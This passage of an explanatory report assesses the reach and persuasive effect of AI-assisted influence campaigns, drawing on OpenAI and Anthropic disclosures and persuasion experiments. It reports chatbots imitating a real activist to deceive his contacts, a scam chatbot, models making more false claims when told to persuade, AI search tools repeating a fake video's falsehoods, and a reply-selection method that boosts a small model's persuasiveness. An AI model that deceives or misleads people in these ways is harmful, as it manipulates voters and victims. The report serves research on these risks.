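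Even an elaborate deception could attract few readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a supposed research institute with its own "sovereignty" index, which favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. These posts typically got few views, although the Telegram channels in the network had 10,000–20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

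OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts affected how many people saw the posts more than the use of AI text did. In the Rybar case, an operator had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six accounts posted one each. Views ranged from 57, for an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for an account with more than 600,000 followers.

This comparison shows that AI text doesn't create an audience by itself. AI wrote all six tweets, so we can't tell from them whether AI text does better or worse than human writing. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 but follower counts by a factor of only about 725, so something besides follower count, such as the wording or the platform's recommendations, may have affected views.

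Higher output could still help a campaign that needs only an occasional success. The Chinese user's reports claimed that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. If that rate held, ten times as many posts would bring ten times as many successes. But the rate would probably fall, because new fake accounts have few followers and platforms remove many of them. Platforms took down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days, by the user's own count.

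In Anthropic's cases, propaganda reached the most people through state media. In the Central African Republic, a radio station founded by the Russian mercenary group Wagner broadcast the material every day. Employees and contractors of Russian outlets also used Claude to prepare articles and broadcast captions, and at least some of this text went on air. State broadcasters already have audiences without AI, but AI lets their staff produce more.

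### What the ratings leave out

The Breakout Scale rates a campaign by where its material spread. Researchers can use it without measuring whether anyone behaved differently, according to Brookings, the think tank that published it. A campaign can therefore get a high rating even if few people paid attention to it. The campaign in Argentina, which defended an alleged cult leader, typically got single-digit engagement on its Facebook posts, but it reached Category Four because regional news sites published some of its articles.

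A campaign with a low rating can also do serious harm. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that want to go viral but has limits for others. The operation linked to UAE officials wrote testimony for two speakers to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where it would have needed to reach only a few diplomats. Much of the Chinese "special operations" work aimed to frighten dissidents into silence. Its reports claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up, which a harassment campaign can achieve without reaching the public.

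AI companies also see an unusual sample of campaigns. They often catch a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, which partly explains the low engagement. Campaigns that run on local models, or that nobody detects, could be more or less successful. OpenAI also has a stake in the June findings, since it needs data centres and was a target. It acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns many Americans already had, so their involvement is no reason to dismiss those concerns.

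Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia give much more alarming figures for a week-long campaign by AI agents against a heart medication. They report that it reached over 85,000 people, that 347 real users repeated its claims, and that searches for natural heart supplements rose by 35%. But they don't say how anyone measured these effects or whether the campaign ran on real platforms, so the figures are weak evidence against the low engagement that OpenAI and Anthropic recorded.

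### What persuasion experiments found

Experiments find much larger effects on people who talk to a chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them with a control group that had no such conversation.

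The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by about 12 points on average. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 points and Grok 3 by 9. A month after the first experiment, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive methods could move opinion by 16 points, or by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

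Additional training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than a model's size did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but trained differently differed by 3.5 points. Knowing the user's views and personal details added less than half a point on average, so these results don't support the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring arguments to each person.

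Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. The instruction also made some models less truthful. The share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, because another model told to make things up made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore gain more from a model that presents many relevant facts than from one that makes false claims, and a misinformation score doesn't measure how well a model presents facts to persuade.

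Safeguards on the best hosted models can't prevent this kind of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Another model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, chose the reply it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The training conversations would be the hardest part to obtain, since each requires a person willing to talk and report their opinions.

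*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a later study, compared chatbots with human persuaders. It randomly assigned some Americans to chat with a model about tuition for illegal immigrants, and others to watch a video of a human advocate or an unrelated video. The advocate's video lasted only 30–60 seconds. If the chatbot does better in such a test, it may be because people spent longer with it and could reply, rather than because AI argues better than a person.

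### Willing participants and scrolling readers

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had signed up for a study, and those who talked to a persuasive chatbot did so for nine minutes on average and could get answers to their objections. A propaganda campaign usually reaches people scrolling through social media, who give a post a few seconds, see it among rival messages and friends' photos, and can't easily question it. They may also ignore it because the account is unfamiliar.

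Conversation explains only part of the effect. In the same experiments, people who read a 200-word message written by AI moved by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for those who talked to the model. Getting people's attention may therefore matter more than getting them to reply.

A rough calculation shows how quickly inattention reduces the effect. Suppose 100,000 people see a post and 2% read it as carefully as the participants did. If those readers move by 7 points, the average change across all 100,000 is 0.14 points. If one person in 1,000 agrees to a full conversation and moves by 10 points, the average change is only 0.01 points. The conversation is more persuasive for each person, but the post does more in total because more people read it. (These shares are illustrative. Hackenburg and colleagues say it's unclear how many people would keep up a demanding political discussion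 with AI outside a survey.)

Some operators have found ways to start long conversations. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to Indonesian men and sent them first to a flirtatious chatbot, then to people who used ChatGPT to write their messages. It probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The men thought they were talking to a possible partner, so they had a reason to keep talking that a stranger who wants to discuss politics can't usually offer.

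The network linked to the Iranian opposition group used trust similarly. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style in live political conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts didn't know that AI was involved. The network received only a Category Two rating, but its method is closer to those used in the successful experiments than to publishing thousands of posts that nobody reads. The number of people it persuaded is unknown.

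People also choose to ask chatbots about politics, which gives a propagandist an audience without any fake accounts. A chatbot with a built-in political slant, as some Chinese models have, can influence these users directly. Outsiders can also try to influence the sources a chatbot consults. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports concern about this ahead of the November elections, although it wasn't clear that these countries were then using AI to target the elections.

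A few days later, false material did reach users this way. On October 20, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated some of its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which describes the video as Russia-linked and probably AI-generated. A voter who asked one of these tools about Talarico might have trusted the answer more than a stranger's post. The tools needed a better way to judge their sources. Refusal training and checks on users would not have addressed this, because the voter's question was innocent and the tool was trying to answer it.
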